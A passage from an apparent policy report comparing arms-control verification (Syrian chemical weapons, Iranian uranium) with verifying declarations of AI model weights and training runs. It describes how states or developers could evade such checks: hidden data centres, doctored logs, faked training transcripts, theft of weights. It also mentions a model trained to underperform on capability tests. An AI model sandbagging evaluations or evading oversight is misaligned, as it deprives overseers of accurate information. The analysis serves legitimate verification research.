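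Obstacles remained despite Syria's cooperation. Syria had reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site in the Aleppo area, but they disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. After Assad's fall, Israel bombed known chemical weapons stocks in Syria, saying it wanted to keep them from radicals. The strikes may have destroyed dangerous weapons, but also evidence of what Syria had. After Iraq and South Africa, Kelley had warned against destroying such evidence. In March 2026 the OPCW's staff had to leave Syria because of the US and Israel's war with Iran.

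They returned that spring, and in May a team visited several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. Syrian teams had already scouted four suspected sites in the coastal and northern areas and sent reports on them to the OPCW, which probably helped. The inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

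Syria and the OPCW then followed the convention's normal procedure. In June Syria amended its declaration to add another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In July the Executive Council approved arrangements for inspecting the stores and verifying the destruction, and restored Syria's rights. In August inspectors confirmed that the stored items matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. These were the first Syrian chemical munitions the OPCW had verified as destroyed since 2014.

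Work was continuing at the end of November. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new Director-General, told a conference of members that Syria had made "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). At the same conference, Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, announced that the country had destroyed a first chemical missile from the old stock under OPCW verification, according to a state news agency report, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

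Russia's delegate responded to the May discoveries by urging the OPCW's supporters to "cool their ardour" until somebody had checked the findings carefully. The new government has a motive to make its predecessor look guilty, but the new finds fit traces that inspectors collected before 2021 while Assad's officials watched, and the new government could not have planted those.

Much of the old account remains unsettled despite the discoveries. The United States described the munitions due for destruction in August as empty bombs and rockets, so finding them does not explain what became of the hundreds of tonnes of agent. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not believe Syria could ever produce a 100% accurate declaration.

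### Iran's uranium since June 2025

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235,

which is between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has likewise said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Grossi added that this did not mean Iran had one. Uranium at 60% needs only a little more enrichment to reach the 90% typical of weapons.

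Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined in before the campaign ended twelve days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025), but this access later shrank. A year later, Grossi told the agency's Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

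IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on material this highly enriched, but by mid-November 2026 inspectors had gone 17 months without one. In June the agency had told its members that it could not give the stock's size, composition or whereabouts, or confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching. In September, according to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi said the agency was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at Iran's declared facilities and had lost continuity of knowledge of both the low-enriched and the highly enriched uranium.

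Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, which the IAEA has never seen. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. In a confidential report in November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors therefore cannot confirm that the plant matches Iran's declaration.

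Iranian officials have argued that safeguards rules contain no procedure for inspecting attacked facilities. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the November Board meeting that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. The safeguards agreement does not exempt damaged plants, and the uranium in them needs checking more urgently than uranium in intact plants. Iran's worry that inspection reports could help an enemy choose targets is easier to understand, but Iran could ask for stricter confidentiality without refusing all access.

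### Why lost continuity is hard to restore

Uranium is so dense that 440.9 kg of it would take up only about 23 litres as metal. As uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, it would take up about 130 litres, roughly enough to fill a bathtub. Operators have to divide it among many small containers to prevent a chain reaction, but a few lorries could still move the whole stock in one night.

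Its radiation cannot be detected from a distance either. Uranium-235 gives off fairly weak gamma rays, and a metre or two of soil stops almost all of them. A satellite therefore cannot detect a container in a tunnel, although an inspector with a detector can easily recognise one at close range.

If Iran opened every site tomorrow and inspectors found 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, another 40.9 kg would still be missing. It would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. Iran might say that the bombs had burst some containers and scattered the contents. Inspectors could confirm a leak by sampling the rubble, but they would have to estimate its size from scattered samples of a huge, uneven heap of debris. Even the United States could not account for all its own plutonium after decades of work in plants that it controlled and that had never been bombed.

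Finding all 440.9 kg would be much better, but it would not prove that inspectors had found everything. The agency has no independent record of Iranian production after June 2025, so it does not know how much there should be. Iran could, in principle, have removed some of the original stock and replaced it by enriching uranium from its low-enriched supply. Inspectors would therefore also have to measure that supply, find out whether the Isfahan plant had operated, and look for any other plant that might have.

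Inspectors may be able to recover some of their earlier knowledge of the uranium. If they dug out a container with the agency's seal intact, they could link it to their earlier records with little new work. If the container had been opened, a laboratory could compare the uranium's composition with earlier samples. Each container recovered this way would leave less uranium to account for. But the longer inspectors are kept out, the more possibilities they have to rule out. During an earlier dispute over monitoring equipment in Iran, Grossi told the Board that the agency's confidence in its continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time", according to Crisis Group. The present gap is already many times longer than the agency thinks a prepared state would need to turn such material into bomb components.

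### Hidden stocks remain findable

Neither case suggests that inspectors can quickly find a stock that a government is determined to hide. Assad's government kept its undeclared munitions hidden until it fell, more than eleven years after it submitted its list, and Syrians died in chemical attacks in the meantime. Iran could build a weapon before anyone located its uranium.

Even so, a hidden physical stock still exists somewhere. Syria's buried barrels had rusted, but laboratories could still identify what was in them. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so Iran's stock will not decay noticeably during negotiations. Weapons and nuclear material also need stores, guards and transport, and the people who provide these can talk when a government falls or they stop fearing it. They can lead inspectors to material that can be counted, sampled and destroyed, whereas inspectors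 who find one copy of a file learn little about how many others exist.

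## The first duties to report AI models, and the first comparisons with arms control (2023 to 2026)

In October 2023 the US government ordered companies to report who owned and held the weights of their most capable AI models. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but it is probably the closest any government has come to requiring a declaration of model holdings. The reporting laws in force in late 2026 are narrower. Over the same period, researchers began to study how inspectors could check such reports, and several used the nuclear and chemical arms control treaties as their starting point.

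### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon. Companies developing or planning to develop such a model had to report their training plans, their safety test results, who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected the weights from theft.

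Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used the amount of computing as an interim test. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where they were and how powerful they were, starting at 10²⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster of that size has about 100,000 of them. At full speed it would reach the threshold for models in

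10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training takes longer because chips don't run at full speed. Still, if a company had reported such a cluster and no large model, officials would have had reason to ask why. The order also called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers. Officials could have compared these reports with one another, much as the OPCW compares the trade figures of exporting and importing countries.

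In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would notify the bureau by email of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, including who owned and possessed the weights, and companies would have 30 days to answer. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds.

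A company with nothing more to report would have to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. This is sensible because a company would have to lie in writing to hide a model, and a written lie is easier to punish than silence. The CWC similarly requires each member to state whether it has chemical weapons, even if the answer is no.

The proposal had a large gap as an inventory of weights, though. Only training a model or acquiring a cluster triggered the duty to report, so a company that had received a copy of someone else's weights had nothing to report. The bureau could return an incomplete answer for correction within 14 days, but the proposal set up no inspections to check for omitted models. The government did already have the power to inspect premises and take sworn testimony under the Defense Production Act.

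President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. The bureau had not finalised its rule by then. AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

A week before the revocation, the outgoing administration had also published an export control on model weights. Companies would have had to comply from May 2025, and their licence applications would have given officials a record of some transfers abroad. But the new administration told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

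Federal policy since then has relied on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow. Whether a model is covered depends on a classified test of its hacking abilities, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a covered model is missing.

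Hogue-Spears, a commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, argues that existing security laws give the government no obvious basis for compelling companies to submit their models. The 2023 order did have a legal basis for requiring written reports, which is a smaller demand than requiring the models themselves.

### Reporting laws in late 2026

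The European Union, China, California and New York all require some AI developers to report to the authorities, but none requires a list of every copy of a model's weights.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Search for unreported models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | That the model meets the threshold, within two weeks | No routine search, but the European Commission can add a model to its list without a notice |
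| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services that could influence public opinion | The service, its algorithm and a security assessment | Officials look for unregistered public services |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Details of each newly released model, and serious safety incidents | No routine search, but the law protects employees who report dangers |
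| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | The company's registration, its safety framework and serious incidents | No routine search |

The European duty comes closest to a declaration of models. A developer must notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way. A panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to models it has missed. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act mainly covers models on the European market, and it exempts military ones. A laboratory that kept a powerful model for its own research might never have to report it.

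China's rules, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. In 2025 the internet regulator ran a campaign against AI products that had skipped registration. It could find these products by looking online, as any customer could, but it could not find a model on a company's private servers that way.

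California goes a little further on unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries could reveal that an unreleased model exists, although the state depends on developers to write them honestly. New York's law largely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also requires large developers to register with the state, which gives officials a list of the companies but not of the models they hold.

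### A register of models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each government set up a fuller register of its country's most capable models. Developers would enter a model before releasing it, giving its size, the computing and data used to train it, its test results and the security around it. Twice a year they would update the entry or confirm that it was still accurate. To limit paperwork, they could group related models into families and keep full details only for the most capable members, so a company would not have to file a separate entry for each fine-tuned version. Grouping models this way would also make the register less useful as an inventory.

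The proposal draws on registers in other industries. Chemical companies in the EU must register substances they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year, and American laboratories that handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections. McKernon and colleagues consider it odd that AI developers report so much less.

They would enforce registration partly with fines based on a company's turnover, and partly by requiring businesses that use advanced models to check that the models are registered. The second measure could do more to make the register complete, because a developer selling an unregistered model would need customers willing to break the law too, and any of them might report it. It would do nothing about a model with no outside customers, such as one that a government used for hacking or a company used to speed up its own research.

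### What counted as a nuclear failure

Researchers who compared AI with arms control focused more on checking reports than on collecting them. Baker examined three kinds of nuclear agreement: those against the spread of weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. Baker counted a verification system as having failed if it did not detect a serious violation by a state.

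By that measure the older IAEA agreements failed repeatedly. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while bound by them, and the agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. These were all failures of completeness. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under these safeguards.

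The strongest systems for verifying missile limits and test bans had clean records but had rarely faced a serious challenge, as had the Additional Protocol. Baker found only one country, Iran, that had pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol, a judgement Iran disputes. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites there and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

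Baker was cautiously optimistic about AI, but only about training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could keep accounts of chips much as they keep accounts of uranium, whereas algorithms and data are harder to track. The optimism therefore does not extend to small models or to copies of finished ones. It also depends on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could later expand. (Baker did most of this research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team, and OpenAI would be among the companies inspected.)

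The second preparation follows the IAEA's history. The agency's earliest safeguards covered only research reactors. They expanded to other kinds of declared facilities in the 1960s and to undeclared ones in the 1990s. The American reporting order could have been a similar first step, but it depended on presidential authority alone, and the next president cancelled it before anyone could build on it. A state can also leave a treaty, though the consequences are usually more serious.

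### Lessons from the inspectorates

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and concludes that an AI agreement would need strong powers of inspection. Its best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was a member while running a secret germ weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people, and Western governments learned the programme's extent from two defectors.

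They also drew lessons from how the IAEA and OPCW are run. Both reserve seats on their governing bodies for technically advanced countries, and both help members with peaceful uses of the technology, which gives governments a reason to join. But both agencies depend on the UN Security Council for strong enforcement, where a single veto can block it, as happened over Syria. An AI agency with the same arrangement would have trouble acting against the United States or China, since both hold vetoes.

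However, not everything in the case studies about inspections is reliable. Wasil and colleagues write that the OPCW's power to hold challenge inspections plays a crucial part in its effectiveness, but no member has ever requested one. The OPCW's results came from routine visits to declared sites and from the long investigation in Syria. Iraq's hidden nuclear programme also showed that inspectors alone do not guarantee that what a state hides will be found.

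A companion paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), describes ten ways to detect whether a state is violating an agreement. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite images, whistleblowers, electricity use, customs records and financial records. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report their own location or any forbidden use.

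The paper describes a way to evade each method. A state could put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a lake, buy chips through shell companies, or doctor the logs before inspectors arrive. The remedy is to combine methods, so that one catches what another misses. If three methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a secret data centre, and they failed independently, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. In practice, they may fail together. For example, if a state makes its own chips, they won't appear in customs records, and foreign banks will probably have little record of them.

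All ten methods are designed to detect unauthorised training or unauthorised data centres, not extra copies of a finished model. The paper leaves the detection of unauthorised use to later research.

### Matching chips to declared training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the most detailed early plan for checking what developers declare. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) The plan is to check training, starting with a register of who owns each specialised AI chip. Fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips efficiently in 2023, so governments could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to its buyer.

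Each chip would then keep a record of its work. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds only some of the weights. At random times, built-in software would pause the chip, copy the weights in its memory to the owner's storage, and compute a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the copy changes. The chip would keep the hash where the owner could not alter it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

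Inspectors would choose chips at random from the register. They would check each one's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. An owner who did not want foreigners in a data centre could send the chips to a neutral site.

For every hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript of a matching training run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat a few short stretches, starting each from one saved copy and checking that they arrived close to the next. They would use computers that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection, to protect the developer's secrets. If the transcript was genuine, inspectors could see whether the run had broken the rules. Failure to produce a transcript would itself be suspicious.

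Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 1%, for an undeclared run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being an innocent one. If inspectors choose 300, the chance that they miss the run is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

so they catch it about 95% of the time. This assumes that every chip in the run has saved an incriminating snapshot. In Shavit's example a chip saves one every ten days on average, so about 5% of chips would save none in a month. That lowers the chance of detection to about 94%, and inspectors would need 314 chips to get back to 95%.

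The calculation resembles the one for uranium containers, where inspectors also had to find a falsified 1% and needed to open 259 containers out of 1,000. For a large stock, the number of items to inspect depends almost entirely on the share involved in the cheating. If the secret run used 1% of the company's chips, inspectors would need to check about 300, whether the company owned 100,000 or a million. If it used only 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000.

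Large training runs are therefore much easier to detect than small ones. The table gives Shavit's estimates of how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end. The last two rows are projections of future models.

| Undeclared run | Operations | Chips inspected a year, from 100,000 | Chips inspected a year, from 10 million |
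|---|---|---|---|
| Size of GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| Size of PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected larger model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected very large model | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Several companies might each lend a few chips to a secret training run, so Shavit also considered sampling the whole world's stock. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to catch a run of 10²⁵ operations. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the job would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. It would take more inspectors as the world acquired more and faster chips, or if better algorithms let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing.

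### Unsolved problems and missing parts

Shavit presented the plan as a list of problems to solve, some of them hard. Researchers had already found ways to fake the kind of transcript the plan needs. For instance, a developer might falsely claim that a snapshot showed the random numbers with which training begins, or present one long run as several short ones. Requiring every run to start from numbers generated by a known formula would block both tricks, but nobody had proved that other tricks were impossible.

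AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the plan had no reliable way to tell which jobs should leave snapshots. Chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. If a government suspected that a chipmaker was helping its own country to cheat, it would have little reason to trust the chipmaker's software.

Researchers have made some progress on transcripts. Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, with tests that caught all the known attacks on earlier methods, though the language models they used were far smaller than those an agreement would cover. Some of the hardware groundwork exists too. By 2023, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt a shared, open design for the part of a chip that checks that the chip's software has not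 been altered.

Chipmakers have also sold chips that restrict their own use. In 2021 Nvidia released graphics cards that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Wasil and colleagues cite these cards as the closest precedent for chips that report forbidden AI training. The precedent is not encouraging, because within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one card, and miners later found ways around it on others.

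No government is known to have adopted any other part of the system, whether a complete register of AI chips, a requirement that chips log snapshots of weights, or inspections of a sample of those chips. Later designs monitor chips in other ways. Even the complete system would check only how developers train models, because, as Shavit acknowledges, anyone who holds the resulting weights can copy them undetectably.

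## Why a list of model weights is harder to prove complete than a list of weapons

Plutonium and nerve agent have physical properties that help inspectors look for hidden stocks. Model weights lack almost all of those properties, so an undeclared copy is much harder to detect. How much this matters depends on what a hidden copy is worth to its holder, which depends on the purpose of the agreement.

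### Copying leaves the books balanced

Nuclear accounting works because removing material from a plant leaves less of it there, and the loss appears as material unaccounted for (MUF). Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no loss to detect. If a company declares four copies of a model, each in a different data centre, and somebody makes a fifth, the next stocktake will still find four and show no discrepancy.

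A careful company would log every new copy as a receipt, but the entry exists only if the person or program that makes the copy records it. At a plutonium plant, weighing the material reveals a loss even if the clerk doesn't report it.

Undeclared plutonium, like an undeclared copy of a model, doesn't show up as missing from the records. But inspectors can still estimate how much nuclear material could exist, as they did for South Africa's enriched uranium. They can't use a model's history to set a similar upper limit on the number of copies. If they know that a company finished training a model in March, they know that at least one copy existed then. By June there might be one copy or ten thousand, because each new copy takes up only some storage space.

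### One copy is enough

The rule that tells inspectors how many uranium containers to open depends on d, the number of items a cheat has to falsify. A cheat who wants to keep a model needs only one copy, so d = 1 and the rule shrinks to

n = N(1 − β).

For a million drives and a 5% chance of failure, this gives

n = 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.05) = 950,000.

Inspectors who sample must therefore still check 950,000 of a million drives. In the uranium store, they could leave about three-quarters of the containers unopened, because the cheat had to empty ten of them.

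A cheat who keeps more copies is easier to catch. Inspectors would need to check about 259,000 of the million drives if ten held hidden copies, but only about 3,000 if a thousand did. Sampling could therefore expose a large secret operation, but probably not a single copy kept in reserve. Starting from that one copy, if the cheat duplicated each copy over its own one-gigabit-per-second connection, the number of copies of a one-terabyte model would double about every two and a quarter hours and pass a thousand in less than a day.

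Finding a hidden copy also resolves less than finding an empty container. Both expose a false declaration, but to make the list of copies complete again, inspectors would have to find every other copy without knowing how many there were. If there were three others and they checked 95% of the drives, they would have about an 86% chance of finding all three (0.95³).

Reading the drives is less of an obstacle than it seems from these figures, because inspectors can sample each drive instead of reading all of it. A one-terabyte model fills a twentieth of a 20-terabyte drive, so inspectors who read 59 small blocks from random places on the drive have a 95% chance of hitting at least one block of the model. Software can do that in about a second, so checking a million networked drives would be manageable if the data on them were readable.

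The larger difficulty is knowing how many places to search. In a uranium store, inspectors can count the containers. A copy of a model could be on any large enough drive in the country, or on many abroad, and nobody knows how many such drives there are. Suppose inspectors check 950,000 of a million declared drives and think a hidden copy is as likely to be on a declared drive as somewhere else. Their chance of finding it is then 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. This estimate is generous, because a cheat would have good reason to avoid the declared drives.

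### Nothing to weigh or detect

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked very similar. They told the two apart by measuring neutrons, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Treaty inspectors have generally relied on such physical measurements, which outside experts can check against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent to these measurements.

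*Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a Help Net Security news article, remarks that software leaves "nothing to weigh or count". The work it covers is mainly about how to predict what a military model will do, but the same lack of a physical signal makes copies hard to count. No practical scale can distinguish a drive that holds a model from a blank one.

Chips give off faint radiation when they run a program. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, suggested fitting military systems such as drones with a monitor to detect changes in this radiation, which could mean that somebody had altered the software after an inspection. That might work for a machine that inspectors have already examined and can revisit, but the monitor could not detect model weights stored on an unplugged drive, because no program is running.

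Inspectors who can read a drive will usually recognise a model on it, because few other files consist of a trillion numbers in regular blocks. But encryption scrambles a file so that it looks like random data to anyone without the secret key. An encrypted model therefore looks the same as a hospital's encrypted patient records or a bank's encrypted backups.

An agreement could require the holder to decrypt anything the inspectors chose and treat refusal as a breach. This would help with a company's own files, but cloud companies also store a lot of data for customers who keep the keys themselves, and could truthfully say they were unable to decrypt it. People also lose keys, and inspectors could not easily tell a real loss from a pretended one. In a chemical inspection, the host can lift the corner of a cover to show that the machine underneath is harmless. Most encrypted data is also harmless,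 but the inspector has to see the contents to confirm it.

### Training leaves traces, but copying leaves almost none

Developers cannot easily hide the training of a leading model. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. If a company runs 100,000 of them at full power for 90 days, the chips alone use

0.7 kW × 100,000 × 2,160 hours ≈ 151 million kilowatt-hours.

That requires a large building and a lot of electricity and cooling. Help Net Security's article suggests that monitors could track this computing much as they track nuclear material. A portable drive that draws 10 watts while receiving a one-terabyte file uses about 0.02 kilowatt-hours, roughly one seven-billionth of that electricity.

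A copy sent over a network may appear in traffic records, but these normally belong to the company under inspection and cover only a limited period. An agreement signed in 2027 would also have to cover copies that people made in 2025, when nobody was keeping records for inspectors.

The nuclear agreements drafted around 1970 had a similar gap, because they gave inspectors little ability to find secret plants. Baker collects experts' explanations for this. Negotiators apparently expected national intelligence agencies to notice such plants and report them. They also thought most states would find it too difficult to build every stage of nuclear fuel production themselves. But Iraq showed that intelligence agencies could miss a large programme, and the technology became easier to obtain.

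Both assumptions are reasonable today for secretly training a leading model, which takes scarce chips and a building that satellites can see, but neither is reasonable for copying one. An employee with access to the weights needs no rare skill or equipment to copy them, and an intelligence agency has nothing to photograph.

### What a hash proves

Checking a declared item is easier with weights than with uranium, because a hash, or file fingerprint, lets inspectors check a declared file exactly. A common type of hash is 256 bits long, which prints as 64 characters, even for a model of several terabytes. It has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

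Suppose a company declares a model's hash in January, and in June an inspector recalculates the hash from the company's file on a computer both sides trust. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed by a single bit. The check has no measurement error, whereas a plutonium plant's accounts may be uncertain by 1%. The company also gives away no secrets, because nobody can work out the weights from the hash. Mittelsteadt proposed using hashes this way for weapons software, so that inspectors could return years later and confirm that it was still the version they had approved.

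A matching hash does not show that the model is the one the company described, because even a file of random numbers has a valid hash. To check the description, inspectors have to run and test the model or connect the hash to the model's training records, as in Shavit's plan.

A hash match also doesn't show how many copies exist, because every exact copy has the same hash. Inspectors can tell uranium containers apart and count them because each seal has its own number, but identical files have no distinguishing mark.

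Inspectors could also search other drives for files that match the declared hashes. A match on an undeclared drive would be strong evidence of a false declaration. Finding no match would be very weak evidence that the declaration is complete, because changing one weight out of a trillion produces a completely different hash and leaves the model working just as well.

### A list without fixed items

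In early 2024 a model of unknown origin called Miqu appeared online and did surprisingly well in tests. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, then said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The file was a quantised version of an older Mistral model, with the weights rounded to make it smaller. Mistral had trained the older model starting from Meta's Llama 2, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

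The leaked file was made from Llama 2 through Mistral's retraining and then the rounding, and each step changed the hash. An inspector who searched the internet for the hash of Mistral's full-size model would not have found Miqu. Mensch added that the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a maker recognise its own model. A watermark may survive changes that alter the hash, although further training can weaken or erase it.

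Arms control agreements use a common unit to account for changes of form. Inspectors count the kilograms of uranium-235 in a container whether the uranium is a metal, a powder or a gas. The chemical convention counts a two-part weapon by the nerve agent it could produce. AI models have no comparable unit, so an agreement would need another rule for deciding which files to list.

A declaration could count every model that descends from a listed one. Inspectors could partly test this by comparing files, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. The comparison would miss distilled models, which share none of the original's weights.

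A declaration could instead include every model that scores above a certain level in tests. This would include distilled models, but inspectors would have to run each file, and the results would depend on which questions they chose and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests.

The amount of computing used in training, which current European and Californian rules rely on, is simpler to state. But it poorly predicts what a small distilled model can do, since much of the computing went into training the teacher model. An agreement would probably need to combine a rule about what a model was derived from with one about what it can do, and accept disputes over borderline files.

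The list would also go out of date quickly. A company that fine-tunes a model every week for each of 200 customers produces 10,400 new files a year. Developers also save unfinished versions during training, and one saved in the last few days of training may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Chemical companies report their past activity once a year, and nuclear plants report changes monthly. At either pace, many entries in a model inventory would be obsolete by the time an inspector read them.

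### Copies the holder does not know about

An honest company can file an incomplete list because somebody else has taken a copy. In late February 2023, Meta began accepting requests for access to its LLaMA model. A week later, on 3 March, somebody posted the model on the message board 4chan, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*. It was available as a torrent, a download in which users pass pieces of a file to one another, so no central record shows who obtained a full copy. If Meta had filed a list the next day of every copy it knew about, the list would have left out many others.

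A more recent theft took weeks to become public. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that intruders had used its internal credentials. In its first public notice, three days later, the company reported no sign that model data had leaked (杨亮, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 2026). On 9 November it said that the breach had affected the "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" of a limited number of customers (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

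A customer that filed an inventory on 31 October might therefore have left out, in good faith, a copy of its unfinished model that thieves had taken more than three weeks earlier. A second intrusion, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The software company Notion heard about the incident only on 2 November, and learned four days later that intruders might have reached its own customers' data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Notion used Fireworks mainly to run open-weight models, so it had few secret weights to lose, but a developer that kept private weights there would have depended on the same chain of notices from the cloud provider to Fireworks and then to its customers.

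An intruder who uses a model without copying its weights does not put the list out of date. In April 2026, members of an online forum reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which only a few companies were testing, through one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems, according to Euronews (2026). The report described people using the model, not taking its weights. Anthropic could not call back a stolen file, but it can cut off an unauthorised user, and its inventory of copies would remain correct.

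Governments would know even less firsthand. Fujimoto and Benz repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving the development of AI. A national declaration would therefore consist largely of what companies had reported, and it would omit whatever they had missed.

A fair agreement would have to let members declare copies they learn about later, as the chemical convention let Libya's new government declare the shells its predecessor had hidden. But a dishonest government could use this rule as an excuse, claiming that thieves had made any undeclared copy inspectors found. Inspectors might be able to use the hash to identify the model, but not to tell who had copied it.

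### Chips, witnesses and locked data centres

There are serious replies to all this. Weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto chips, and inspectors can count chips. The published version of Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so merely holding the model takes

1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5,

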